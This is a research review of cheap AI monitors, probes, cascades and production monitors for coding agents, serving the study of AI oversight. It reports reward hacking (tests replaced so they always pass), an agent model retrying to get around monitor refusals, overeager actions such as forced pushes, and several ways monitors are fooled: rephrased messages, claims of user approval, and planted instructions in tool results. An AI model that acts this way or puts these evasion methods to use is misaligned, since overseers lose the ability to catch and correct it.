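Yang and colleagues' data are mostly single answers. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that includes agents using tools. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task, for example by replacing a program's tests with ones that always pass.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five sources of labelled responses and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each source had been left out once. The model learned to write a single token, YES or NO, and its score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They trained three times per left-out source and averaged the results. The table gives the AUC.

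| Source left out | Material | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | An arithmetic game whose test code the agent can edit | 0.969 | 0.999 | +0.030 |
| Jozdien | Coding problems and literary questions | 0.745 | 0.984 | +0.239 |
| Matonski | Prompts that invite shortcuts | 0.977 | 0.982 | +0.005 |
| MALT | Agents on software and research tasks | 0.881 | 0.937 | +0.056 |
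| TRACE | Coding agents | 0.716 | 0.742 | +0.026 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Short tasks with a flawed scoring rule | 0.869 | 0.729 | −0.140 |
| Average | | 0.859 | 0.895 | +0.036 |

Five of the six sources improved, but without Jozdien the mean change is slightly below zero. The results for MALT and TRACE matter most for monitoring agents, because those sources contain long trajectories with tool calls. Both gains are modest compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.038 for MALT and 0.025 for TRACE.

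The trained 4B model also scored below two inexpensive commercial models. It averaged 0.895 on the same six sources, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.951 with an ordinary prompt and Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 0.943. Llama 4 Scout scored about the same as the trained model, at 0.891.

After training, the model was often more confident when it was wrong. Its negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.550 to 1.373. This doesn't matter much if the operator only uses the scores to decide which trajectories to read first, but it matters more in a cascade, where the stronger model never sees a case that the small model confidently mislabels as harmless.

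Quan and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, leaving School of Reward Hacks out of the training data because supervised training had done worst on it. The model reasoned first and then gave a probability, and the reward was one minus the squared error. AUC on the unseen source rose by 0.018, which is not statistically significant, and the share of answers with a readable probability rose from 61% to 67.5%. Because unreadable answers counted as 50%, some of the AUC gain may come from the model finishing its answers properly more often rather than from better judgement.

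Removing the monitored model's written reasoning from the transcript required no training and had a larger effect. When Quan and colleagues did this, the untrained 4B model's AUC on the pooled data rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but Qwen Flash's AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set. The reasoning may distract a small model even though a stronger one can use it.

The format of the training examples matters as much as their content. In a separate experiment, Quan and colleagues trained one version of the model on free-form responses and another on multiple-choice questions. Each version scored at least 0.997 on new examples in its own format but below 0.5 on the other format. The untrained model had scored 0.783 on free-form responses and 0.587 on multiple-choice questions. Developers therefore can't assume that a monitor trained on short answers will work on tool calls.

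### A specialist with two billion parameters

A researcher tried an even smaller monitor, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, on a different task, judging from a model's answers to questions whether the model had become misaligned. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of a 12-billion-parameter model on insecure code and another on secure code, then trained the monitor on other code samples from the same collection.

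The judge could tell the two copies apart by their answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only a prompt, could not. The difference was statistically significant but small. It may also depend on the judge and the misaligned model having learned from the same collection, since an earlier judge had detected only that a model had been fine-tuned. On code, the judge did about as well as Sonnet overall, but it missed a dangerous command that was not in its training examples and that Sonnet caught.

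The researcher then trained the judge further on 413 conversations and gave it as a tool to a Sonnet-based auditor, an agent that questions a model over many turns to find a hidden quirk. The auditor's success rate at first rose from 48% to 60%, but the overall gain disappeared in a larger set of runs. The judge significantly helped the auditor find one quirk from the judge's training that the auditor had struggled with. It significantly hurt the auditor's performance on another quirk from that training, which the auditor had already been finding by itself. It made no significant difference on two quirks it had not trained on.

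The judge didn't save money either. Sonnet accounted for 97% to 99% of the cost of an audit, and the judge for about 0.01% to 0.02%. A cheap model saves money only if it reduces the expensive model's work, but the auditor mostly used the judge to confirm hypotheses it had already formed, so its investigations were no shorter. When the researcher told the auditor to consult the judge early, audits cost 17% more.

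### Reusing the agent model's own computation

A separate monitor, however small, has to process the whole trajectory again, whereas a probe can reuse the activations that the agent's own model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how well this works at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their study concerns chat users who ask for help with biological weapons, not misaligned agents, but the engineering would be similar.

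As a language model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues trained several cheap detectors on about 70,000 invented prompts, half of them harmful:

- **Mean probe.** It averages the activations over all tokens before scoring them.
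- **Moving-average probe.** It scores each token and keeps a running average, in which the newest token counts for half. The highest value the average reaches is the score for the prompt.
- **Suffix probe.** The developer adds a question at the end of the prompt about whether it is harmful, and the probe reads the activations at the last token.
- **One retrained layer.** The developer copies the model's last layer and trains the copy to answer that question. The copy shares all the earlier layers with the main model, whose own answers don't change.

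The moving average matters when a long text contains a short harmful passage. Suppose five consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.054, barely above the 0.05 it would be without the passage, while the moving average reaches about 0.87. An agent's trajectory can be far longer than a chat prompt, so a mean probe would probably do even worse there.

Cunningham and colleagues compared these detectors with separate, fully trained classifiers of different sizes. The figures below give computation as a percentage of the main model's. They are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

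| Detector | Extra computation | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | The moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | A separate classifier costing 25% |

Reusing a large model's activations can therefore give some of the benefit of size for very little money. Retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve the results. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the small classifiers, which they could have trained for longer.

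They also used each low-compute detector to screen prompts for the largest classifier, which takes as much compute to run as the main model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer in front, the pair used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss in detection. To stay below a tenth, the probe can pass at most 9.9% of harmless prompts to the large classifier. The limit for the retrained layer is 5.75%, because it uses more compute than the probe.

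In some settings the pair did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two make different mistakes, so the small detector screens out more would-be false alarms than real attacks.

The harmful test prompts included 2,500 from people who had attacked other classifiers, but nobody had tried to fool these detectors directly. A probe may be easier to fool than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. The design also requires the model's activations. A company that uses its agent's model through an API generally can't get them, so the model's provider would have to run the probe.

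### A detector that runs on a laptop

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained an even smaller model, with 14 million parameters, from scratch on a laptop in 15 hours. They used Terminal-Wrench, a public set of trajectories in which agents solve command-line tasks, sometimes by cheating. Their model is an encoder. It turns each trajectory into a point on the surface of a sphere rather than writing text.

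Each trajectory has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent got the reward, whether it cheated, and whether someone had told it to cheat. Training pushes two trajectories apart in proportion to the number of labels on which they differ:

target distance = 2 × (number of differing labels) / 3

An agent that followed an instruction to cheat and got the reward differs on two labels from one that solved the task without such an instruction, so training aims to place their points 4/3 apart. After training, a linear classifier uses an agent's point to estimate the chance that the agent cheated.

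On the same 442 trajectories, the encoder detects cheating better than GPT-5.4 as a judge, with an AUC of 0.965 against 0.951. At a 5% false alarm rate, the encoder catches 91% of the cheating and the judge catches 71%. The encoder's headline AUC of 0.947 comes from a set of 690 trajectories, which includes some from agents that were told to cheat but didn't. The set of 442 leaves these out.

The encoder had an advantage, however, because it was trained on other tasks from the same dataset, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. The encoder could also have learned to recognise a style of writing instead of signs of cheating. The cheating agents had followed explicit instructions to cheat, so Terminal-Wrench's developers had a language model rewrite the agents' messages to hide this. The dataset's description doesn't mention rewriting the harmless trajectories. Belenky and colleagues removed 1,246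 of the 3,632 rewritten trajectories because traces of the instructions remained, but the rest may still have had a recognisable style.

Their ablation is consistent with this worry. When they removed the agent's written messages from the input, the encoder's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.621. They then trained a new encoder on commands and outputs alone, which reached 0.763 and caught only 23% of the cheating at a 5% false alarm rate. Large models did much better than the encoder when they also lacked the messages. Terminal-Wrench's own judges scored 0.917, though on a set that excluded agents that had refused to cheat. The commands evidently contain enough information to detect most of the cheating, but the tiny model couldn't extract it.

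This is a problem for catching dishonest agents, because an agent can choose its words more freely than the commands it needs. Belenky and colleagues took 30 trajectories the encoder had caught and had a model rephrase the messages without changing the commands. The encoder then missed seven of them. Its scores can also be erratic. Changing one token in an artificial sequence raised the estimated chance of cheating from 0.3% to 87.7%.

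Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that the encoder costs one ten-thousandth as much as the judge, with a range from a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth. They compare the list price of a GPT-5.4 call, about a cent, with the cost of the electricity a laptop uses in a tenth of a second. A real service would also pay for hardware and staff, but the encoder would almost certainly still be far cheaper. That could make it useful for a first check for reward hacking during training, when a developer has huge numbers of similar trajectories and can keep adding new labelled ones.

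### Specialised detectors or general models

In 2025, researchers who compared ways of detecting misuse argued that developers should rely more on general frontier models and less on specialised detectors. They found that the general models recognised harmful requests better, and they considered the price per query acceptable.

A critic replied that the price per query is the wrong measure. Having a model monitor itself roughly doubles a company's computing costs, which is an enormous sum across all its traffic, however cheap each check is. The critic thought developers already know that spending more improves detection, but don't think the improvement is worth the money. The critic also suspected that the harmless test prompts were too obviously harmless. General models tend to flag ordinary requests for remote dangers, and users would notice even a 1% error rate.

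The researchers said that using a smaller general model to monitor a larger one from the same family would add perhaps 10% to the cost of running the larger model, though they hadn't tested this. Cunningham and colleagues give a higher figure of about 25% for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a company that spends $1 million a month on running its main model, self-monitoring would add about $1 million, a monitor like Haiku $250,000, one retrained layer $42,500 and a probe $1,000.

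The critic is right about total cost, but the case for general models is stronger for agents than for chat. A specialised detector works best when developers know what to look for and can collect thousands of examples, as they can for requests about biological weapons. Misaligned actions are more varied, and trained monitors have been least reliable on kinds absent from their training data. The critic also accepted that strong monitoring is worth paying for in safety-critical uses. These arguably include agents that can move money or change a company's servers, even if they exclude most chatbot conversations.

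## Sharing the work between a cheap model and a strong one

An operator can combine a cheap detector with a strong general model. The cheap one can settle the easy cases and pass the rest to the strong one, or it can read a long trajectory and pick out the passages for the strong one to judge. Either arrangement will almost certainly save money. The effect on detection is much harder to predict, and in one experiment detection worsened enough to make the saving worthless.

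### Fixed rules in front of a judge

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested such a division of work on coding agents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the trajectories from a catalogue of 127 kinds of security incident. In the misaligned trajectories, the agent begins an ordinary task and then, at a marked step, does something like sending passwords to an outside server.

Their hybrid monitor checks each step before it runs. It first compares the step with 847 fixed text patterns to get a confidence between 0 and 1 that the step is harmful. At 0.80 or above the monitor flags the step, and at 0.40 or below it lets the step through. GPT-4.1-mini judges only the steps in between, which made up 25.8% of the total.

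A call to the judge costs $0.0003, and Felicia and colleagues count the patterns as free. A thousand steps therefore cost $0.30 with the judge alone and 0.258 × $0.30 = $0.077 with the hybrid. The saving of 74.2% is the share of steps the judge never reads. Deciding the same share of steps at random would save as much, so the saving doesn't measure how well the patterns work.

The table gives results on 108 misaligned and 108 harmless trajectories from incident types that were not used to develop the rules. The "in time" column gives the share of flagged misaligned trajectories whose first flag fell on the first harmful step or up to three steps later.

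| Monitor | Missed | False alarms | Flagged in time | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 13.9% | 77.8% | 23% | $0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 4.6% | 5.6% | 89% | $0.30 |
| Rules, then GPT-4.1-mini | 24.1% | 44.4% | 40% | $0.077 |

The judge alone caught 103 of the 108 misaligned trajectories, 92 of them in time. The hybrid caught 82, about 33 of them in time. Most of its mistimed flags came too early, on harmless steps that matched a pattern. The rules alone did no better on timing than flagging a random step, which would be in time in 24% of cases.

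The hybrid did so badly because the rules made the final decision on most steps. Unlike the first check in an ordinary cascade, they could flag a step without the judge reviewing it. They could also clear a harmful step that the judge would have caught. Acting immediately on a very high score can work, as it did in Hua and colleagues' method, but only if very high scores are reliable.

At an average of 12.7 steps per trajectory, the hybrid saves about 28 cents on every hundred harmless trajectories but raises 39 more false alarms. That is a saving of less than one cent per extra false alarm, far less than it costs to have a person review one.

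The false alarm result is less certain than it looks in the table, because the order is reversed on a larger set of 1,278 trajectories. The false alarm rates there were 36.4% for the judge, 25.8% for the hybrid and 18.6% for the rules. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more, because the harmless trajectories in the larger one came from the same templates as the rules. That would explain why the rules did better there, but it is less clear why the judge did so much worse. On both sets, a smaller share of detections came in time with the hybrid than with the judge (41% compared with 59% on the larger set).

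Choosing a cheaper judge saved more money than adding the rules did, and it reduced detection much less. Claude Opus 4 cost $15 per thousand steps, 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini. The two models had the same false alarm rate. Opus 4 caught slightly fewer misaligned trajectories (93% against 95%), but a slightly larger share of its detections came in time (93% against 89%).

### A probe in front of a classifier

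A first check works much better if it is used only to select cases for a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat filter of this kind, which Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The filter then averages the two scores with nearly equal weights. When it scored a month of real traffic, its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.038% for an earlier design in which a single classifier read everything. It used about a fortieth of the earlier design's computation. People paid to break the filter found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. Those counts are too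 small to rank the designs, but they show no sign that using less computation weakened the filter.

Part of the saving came from updating the classifier, which cut the cost to about a third. Dividing the work accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. An intermediate version used a small language model instead of a probe as the first check. That model cost a third as much to run as the second classifier, but it read all the traffic while the second classifier read only a tenth, so it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run, made the system about eight times cheaper.

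Combining different kinds of monitors can also work better than a more expensive combination of similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues stopped more attacks by pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the probe than by pairing it with the small language model.

### Choosing which cases to pass on

Most cascades send the strong model the cases that the cheap monitor flags as suspicious, but they can instead send those it classifies with low confidence. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used the second approach with a probe and a language model, and typically matched the language model's performance at a half to a third of its cost. Their task was to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences, not misaligned agents.

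Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that the probe's uncertainty is a poor reason to pay for a second opinion, because the second model may be wrong about the same case. They propose to measure what a call would gain:

v = P_expert(y) − P_probe(y)

Here y is the correct label, and each P is the probability that a monitor assigns to it. The value v is positive if replacing the probe's score with the stronger model's would bring the score closer to y.

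Two of the paper's examples show how ranking by uncertainty can pick the wrong cases to send to the larger model. In the first, the dataset labels a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes. The probe puts the chance of high stakes at 5%, while the larger model, Gemma 3 27B, puts it near 100%, so v is −0.95. Ranking by uncertainty sends this case to the larger model and turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the second, a user asks how to damage someone's car. The probe puts the chance of high stakes near zero and the larger model puts it near 100%, so v is close to +1. Ranking by uncertainty never sends this case to the larger model, because the probe's uncertainty is low.

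The correct label isn't known while the monitor is running, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations. The system calls the larger model when the prediction exceeds a threshold. When the system could call the larger model on 35% of cases, this method improved AUC by 0.040 and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the uncertainty method.

The first calls to the larger model improve detection the most. In a version with simpler probes, the probe alone had an AUC of about 0.81. AUC rose to 0.856 when the larger model read a tenth of the cases and to 0.897 when it read half, so the first tenth gave more than half of the improvement.

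Sending more cases to the second monitor can also make detection worse. Pona and colleagues tried Llama 3.2 1B, which did worse than the probe, as the second monitor. When its score replaced the probe's on every case, the cascade did no better than Llama alone. Their own method sent only about 35% of cases to Llama even when it was allowed to send 80%, and it outperformed the uncertainty method, which sent the full 80%. An operator should therefore check that the second monitor is better than the first on the cases it will receive, because a more expensive model may not be.

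Setting the threshold reliably also costs money. Pona and colleagues used several hundred labelled cases to look for the cheapest threshold that would give at least 80% accuracy. When they accepted any threshold that reached 80% on those cases, accuracy fell below 80% on new cases in 43.6% of 500 trials. Using a statistical test with a margin for error cut the failures to 5.6%, but raised the average share of cases passed to the strong model from 20.8% to 45.2%. In about a third of the trials, no threshold passed the test.

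Agent monitors would probably face a harder version of this problem, since labelled misaligned actions are scarce. The datasets were also balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. Nearly all agent traffic is harmless, so sending 35% of it to the strong model would mean running that model on a great many ordinary trajectories.

### Passing on extracts instead of whole trajectories

The cheap model can also select the text to be scored. In Arike and colleagues' two-call method, extract-and-evaluate, an extractor picks out the suspicious steps and an evaluator scores only those. A one-pass monitor has to find a few relevant steps among hundreds and also judge whether there is a good reason for them. The evaluator only has to make that judgment, and its input contains little irrelevant text.

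Shorter inputs helped slightly in *StepShield* too. GPT-4.1-mini caught 62% of misaligned trajectories in the larger set when it was given the five steps before the current one, and 60% when it was given all the earlier steps. It caught 58% with only the current step, so some context helps.

Suppose a cheap model reads a 50,000-token trajectory and passes a tenth of it to a strong model. At the OpenAI prices used earlier, GPT-6 Luna would read the whole trajectory for $0.005 and GPT-6.2 Astra would read the 5,000 selected tokens for $0.04, compared with $0.40 for the whole trajectory. A cascade that passed on a tenth of the trajectories in full would cost the same on average, $0.045 per trajectory, but Astra would see nothing of the other nine-tenths. With extracts, Astra sees part of every trajectory and writes a reply for each one, so its replies make up more of the total cost. A 1,000-token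 reply would add another $0.04.

In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extractor or the evaluator needs the better model. They used trajectories in which Claude Opus 4.6 does system administration and also pursues a hidden harmful task. The extractor had to select at least ten steps, or every step if the trajectory had fewer than ten. It returned only the step numbers, and software copied the text of those steps for the evaluator. The table gives recall at a 5% false alarm rate on 200 misaligned and 200 harmless trajectories.

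| Extractor | Evaluator | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.81 | 43% |

Upgrading only the evaluator gave 84% of the possible gain in AUC with Qwen3.6-Flash and 91% with GPT-5.4-mini. Upgrading only the extractor gave 21% with Qwen3.6-Flash and no gain with GPT-5.4-mini. Ben-Levi and colleagues report that Arike and colleagues found the same pattern. Upgrading only the evaluator also suits an operator's budget, because the extractor reads nearly all the text and the evaluator very little.

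The recall figures are rough because, with 200 harmless trajectories, the 5% limit depends on the ten with the highest scores. When Ben-Levi and colleagues removed one source of information from the GPT-4.1-mini monitor, its recall rose from 18% to 30%, which looks more like noise than a real benefit. Even the stronger evaluators were inexpensive models, so the test doesn't show how much a frontier model would add.

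It is less certain how much the division itself helps when one model does both jobs. Ben-Levi and colleagues report that it did better than a single reading of the trajectory. However, they had refined the prompts for the two-step monitor and used the benchmark's standard prompt for the single-pass monitor, so some of the gain may come from better prompts. Pramod and colleagues also used one model for both jobs, and their version of the method had no clear advantage over a well-targeted question.

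### Program analysis as evidence

The main experiment in *Back to Basics* gives a weak monitor help from ordinary software. Before the monitor reads a trajectory, three tools add short notes, or hints, to its steps:

- **Links between steps.** A program records which files and packages each step touches. If one step writes a script and a much later step runs it, the hint connects them.
- **Security scans.** Standard scanners search for passwords, keys and commands that affect security, such as changes to a firewall.
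- **A task contract.** GPT-4.1-mini reads only the user's request and lists the operations it permits. Ordinary code then compares each step's effects with the list. If the user asked for one firewall rule and the agent also gave an account administrator rights, the hint points out that nothing in the request covers this.

The contract resembles She and colleagues' staged check, which also compares an action with the user's request, but in that check a model made every comparison. With the contract, a model writes the list once and software does the comparing. The scanners are closer to the fixed patterns in *StepShield*. The important difference is that a scanner match is only evidence, and the monitor can still decide that the step was harmless.

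Ben-Levi and colleagues compared six inexpensive monitors with and without the hints, on 1,037 misaligned and 620 harmless trajectories. The hints raised AUC for all six, by up to 0.21 for the weakest models and up to 0.07 for stronger ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. At a 5% false alarm rate, recall rose by up to 19 percentage points for the weakest models and up to 8 for the stronger ones. The best monitor, Qwen3.6-Flash, still caught only 51.8% of the misaligned trajectories.

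The hints made the monitors' input 16% to 19% longer and changed the length of their output by between −10% and +17%. Ben-Levi and colleagues call this a minimal cost, but writing the contract takes another 2,481 input tokens and 1,202 output tokens per trajectory. For GPT-4.1-mini, the hints and contract together raise the total input from about 33,500 tokens to 42,200 and nearly double the output, from 1,200 to 2,300. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, the same token counts would raise the cost per trajectory by about a third, from 0.40 to 0.54 cents. That is still far cheaper than running a strong model on every trajectory. Developers also have to write and maintain the tools, which Ben-Levi and colleagues built for system administration and refined on other trajectories from the same benchmarks. Agents that do office work would need different tools.

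The hints helped mostly with finding the relevant steps. They raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini, as extractor, selected the labelled harmful step from 66.6% to 90.7%, not far behind Qwen3.6-Flash at 96.9%. This probably explains part of the earlier result that a better extractor adds little, because those monitors had the hints too. Without hints, a weak extractor could often leave out evidence that even a strong evaluator would need.

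Claude Opus 5 classified 1,200 of the failures that occurred without hints. In 621, the monitor missed the harmful action. In 545, it described the action but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score, and in 34 it identified only part of what happened. The hints corrected about a quarter of the 1,200. With hints, monitors rarely missed the harmful action, and most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement.

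An operator can reduce those errors by spending more on the evaluator, even without switching to a larger model. Because the selected steps are short, the operator can have the same evaluator score them several times and average the results. On the 400-trajectory test, using five scores instead of one raised recall from 51% to 60% for Qwen3.6-Flash, from 43% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18% to 22% for GPT-4.1-mini.

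## Monitors in use at AI companies

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has a monitor that produces extra output only where it is likely to help. A mid-priced model checks each risky action before it runs and usually answers with a single word. By contrast, OpenAI has its strongest model read nearly every session of the coding agents its own staff use, in full but only after the session has ended. Both companies described their designs in March 2026.

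| | Claude Code's auto mode | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Model in March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| When it reads | Before an action runs | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Everything, including the agent's reasoning and the tool results |
| What a flag leads to | The agent gets a refusal and tries something else | A person investigates |

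### Saving on output instead of model size

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of these requests and worries that they stop reading them. In auto mode, the monitor decides instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported its launch on March 24.

The one-word first pass and the reasoned second pass use the same prompt except for the last instruction. The shared text is already cached when the second pass begins, so a second check of a flagged action takes little computation beyond the reasoning itself. If that reasoning took 500 tokens, a monitor that reasoned about every action would generate 500 tokens per check. Because the first pass flags only 8.5% of harmless actions, the two-pass monitor would generate an average of about 44 tokens per harmless action.

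This doesn't reduce the input, because Sonnet still has to read the transcript at every check. Anthropic reduces it by exempting low-risk actions and by removing the agent's own messages and all tool results from what the monitor reads.

Anthropic removed the agent's messages and tool results from the monitor's input mainly to make the monitor harder to fool. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action, and reading this may lead a monitor to allow the action. The monitor did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic left the messages and tool results in. A version that read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

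Because Anthropic's monitor doesn't read tool results, it can't trace details to their source. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up. The staged check by She and colleagues looks for this kind of evidence, but details planted in tool results can fool it. Anthropic adds a probe that scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about suspicious text.

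Unlike the staged check, Anthropic's monitor also covers scripts that the agent writes. The monitor is instructed to judge what a command will do, so when the agent runs a script it wrote, the monitor judges the script's contents.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the task as though a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorised. The monitor therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It then reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

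### What the second pass gains and loses

Anthropic measured the first pass alone and the two passes together.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first pass raised about 850 false alarms and the second cleared about 810 of them. The second pass also wrongly cleared 39 leaks and five or six overeager actions that the first had caught. Of what the first pass flagged, the second cleared 95% of the false alarms, 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks. Reasoning therefore helped Sonnet separate harmless actions from dangerous ones, at least among those it had already flagged.

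The second pass helps users greatly because the monitor blocks far fewer harmless actions. With the first pass alone, it would block one harmless action in twelve, and a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 235 checked actions. With both passes, a session would reach the limit after about 5,000. Flags are also much more likely to be correct. If one checked action in 1,000 were overeager, about one in 92 of the first pass's flags would be correct, compared with about one in six for the full monitor.

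The loss is harder to measure. The 17% comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9% to 30%. The interval for leaks is about 4% to 7%, but Anthropic generated those cases artificially.

The interval also assumes that the 52 cases are a random sample of overeager actions, but each was included because an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first pass, which may make the 6.6% too optimistic. That figure corresponds to 3.4 cases out of 52, so it is presumably an average over several runs.

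In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's history with a forced push. The monitor detects the forced push but treats the user's request as permission for it. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It didn't report whether a larger model would make fewer of these mistakes.

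A blocked agent can also try again, though Anthropic tells it to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the monitor missed 17% of dangerous attempts, independently each time, an agent that kept trying would have a 43% chance of getting one through before it reached the limit of three blocks in a row. The true figure should be lower, because the monitor would judge the same question about consent each time, so its misses would not be independent.

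OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar monitor called Auto-review, which checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what agents do after Auto-review refuses a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, almost always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### How the monitor compares with people

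Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how carefully people would otherwise check the agent's actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approvals, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how carefully people check.

It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

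The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The monitor caught 800 that the testers approved, the testers caught 6 that the monitor allowed, and both missed 110. Having a tester check everything the monitor allowed would therefore have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

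The study's testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read the requests more closely. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about subtler mistakes.

The main limitation of the published comparison is that it covers only dangerous commands, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from a different test. Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product, and so far the results come only from its own announcement.

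Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison has a different weakness, because users choose their own mode and may use auto mode for safer work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial cases in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

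#### Attacks on the monitor

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks testing an Anthropic monitor by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo tested the revised monitor on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

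The improvement came mostly from better evidence, as it did when Ben-Levi and colleagues added hints from ordinary software. An operator might therefore benefit more from giving the current monitor the missing facts than from buying a larger one, though Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of the two.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 attacks using planted instructions against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's monitor works, because attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the monitor.

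The same test gives better evidence for OpenAI's Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two-thirds. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review after the test, so the current figures may differ.

### The current classifier and who pays for it

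Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default model for Claude Code's classifier requests. Its documentation now lists Claude Sonnet 5, with exceptions for some set-ups, and users can choose another model, including Sonnet 4.6. The default is still a mid-range model rather than one from Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line. The error rates from March are for Sonnet 4.6 and may no longer hold.

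Anthropic's servers now do the check as part of the agent's own model requests in a growing number of sessions. In these sessions, Claude Code sends separate requests only for actions that this review doesn't cover. If the server reviews a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action. Blocking is safer than letting the action through, but it means a fault in the monitor can stop the agent's work.

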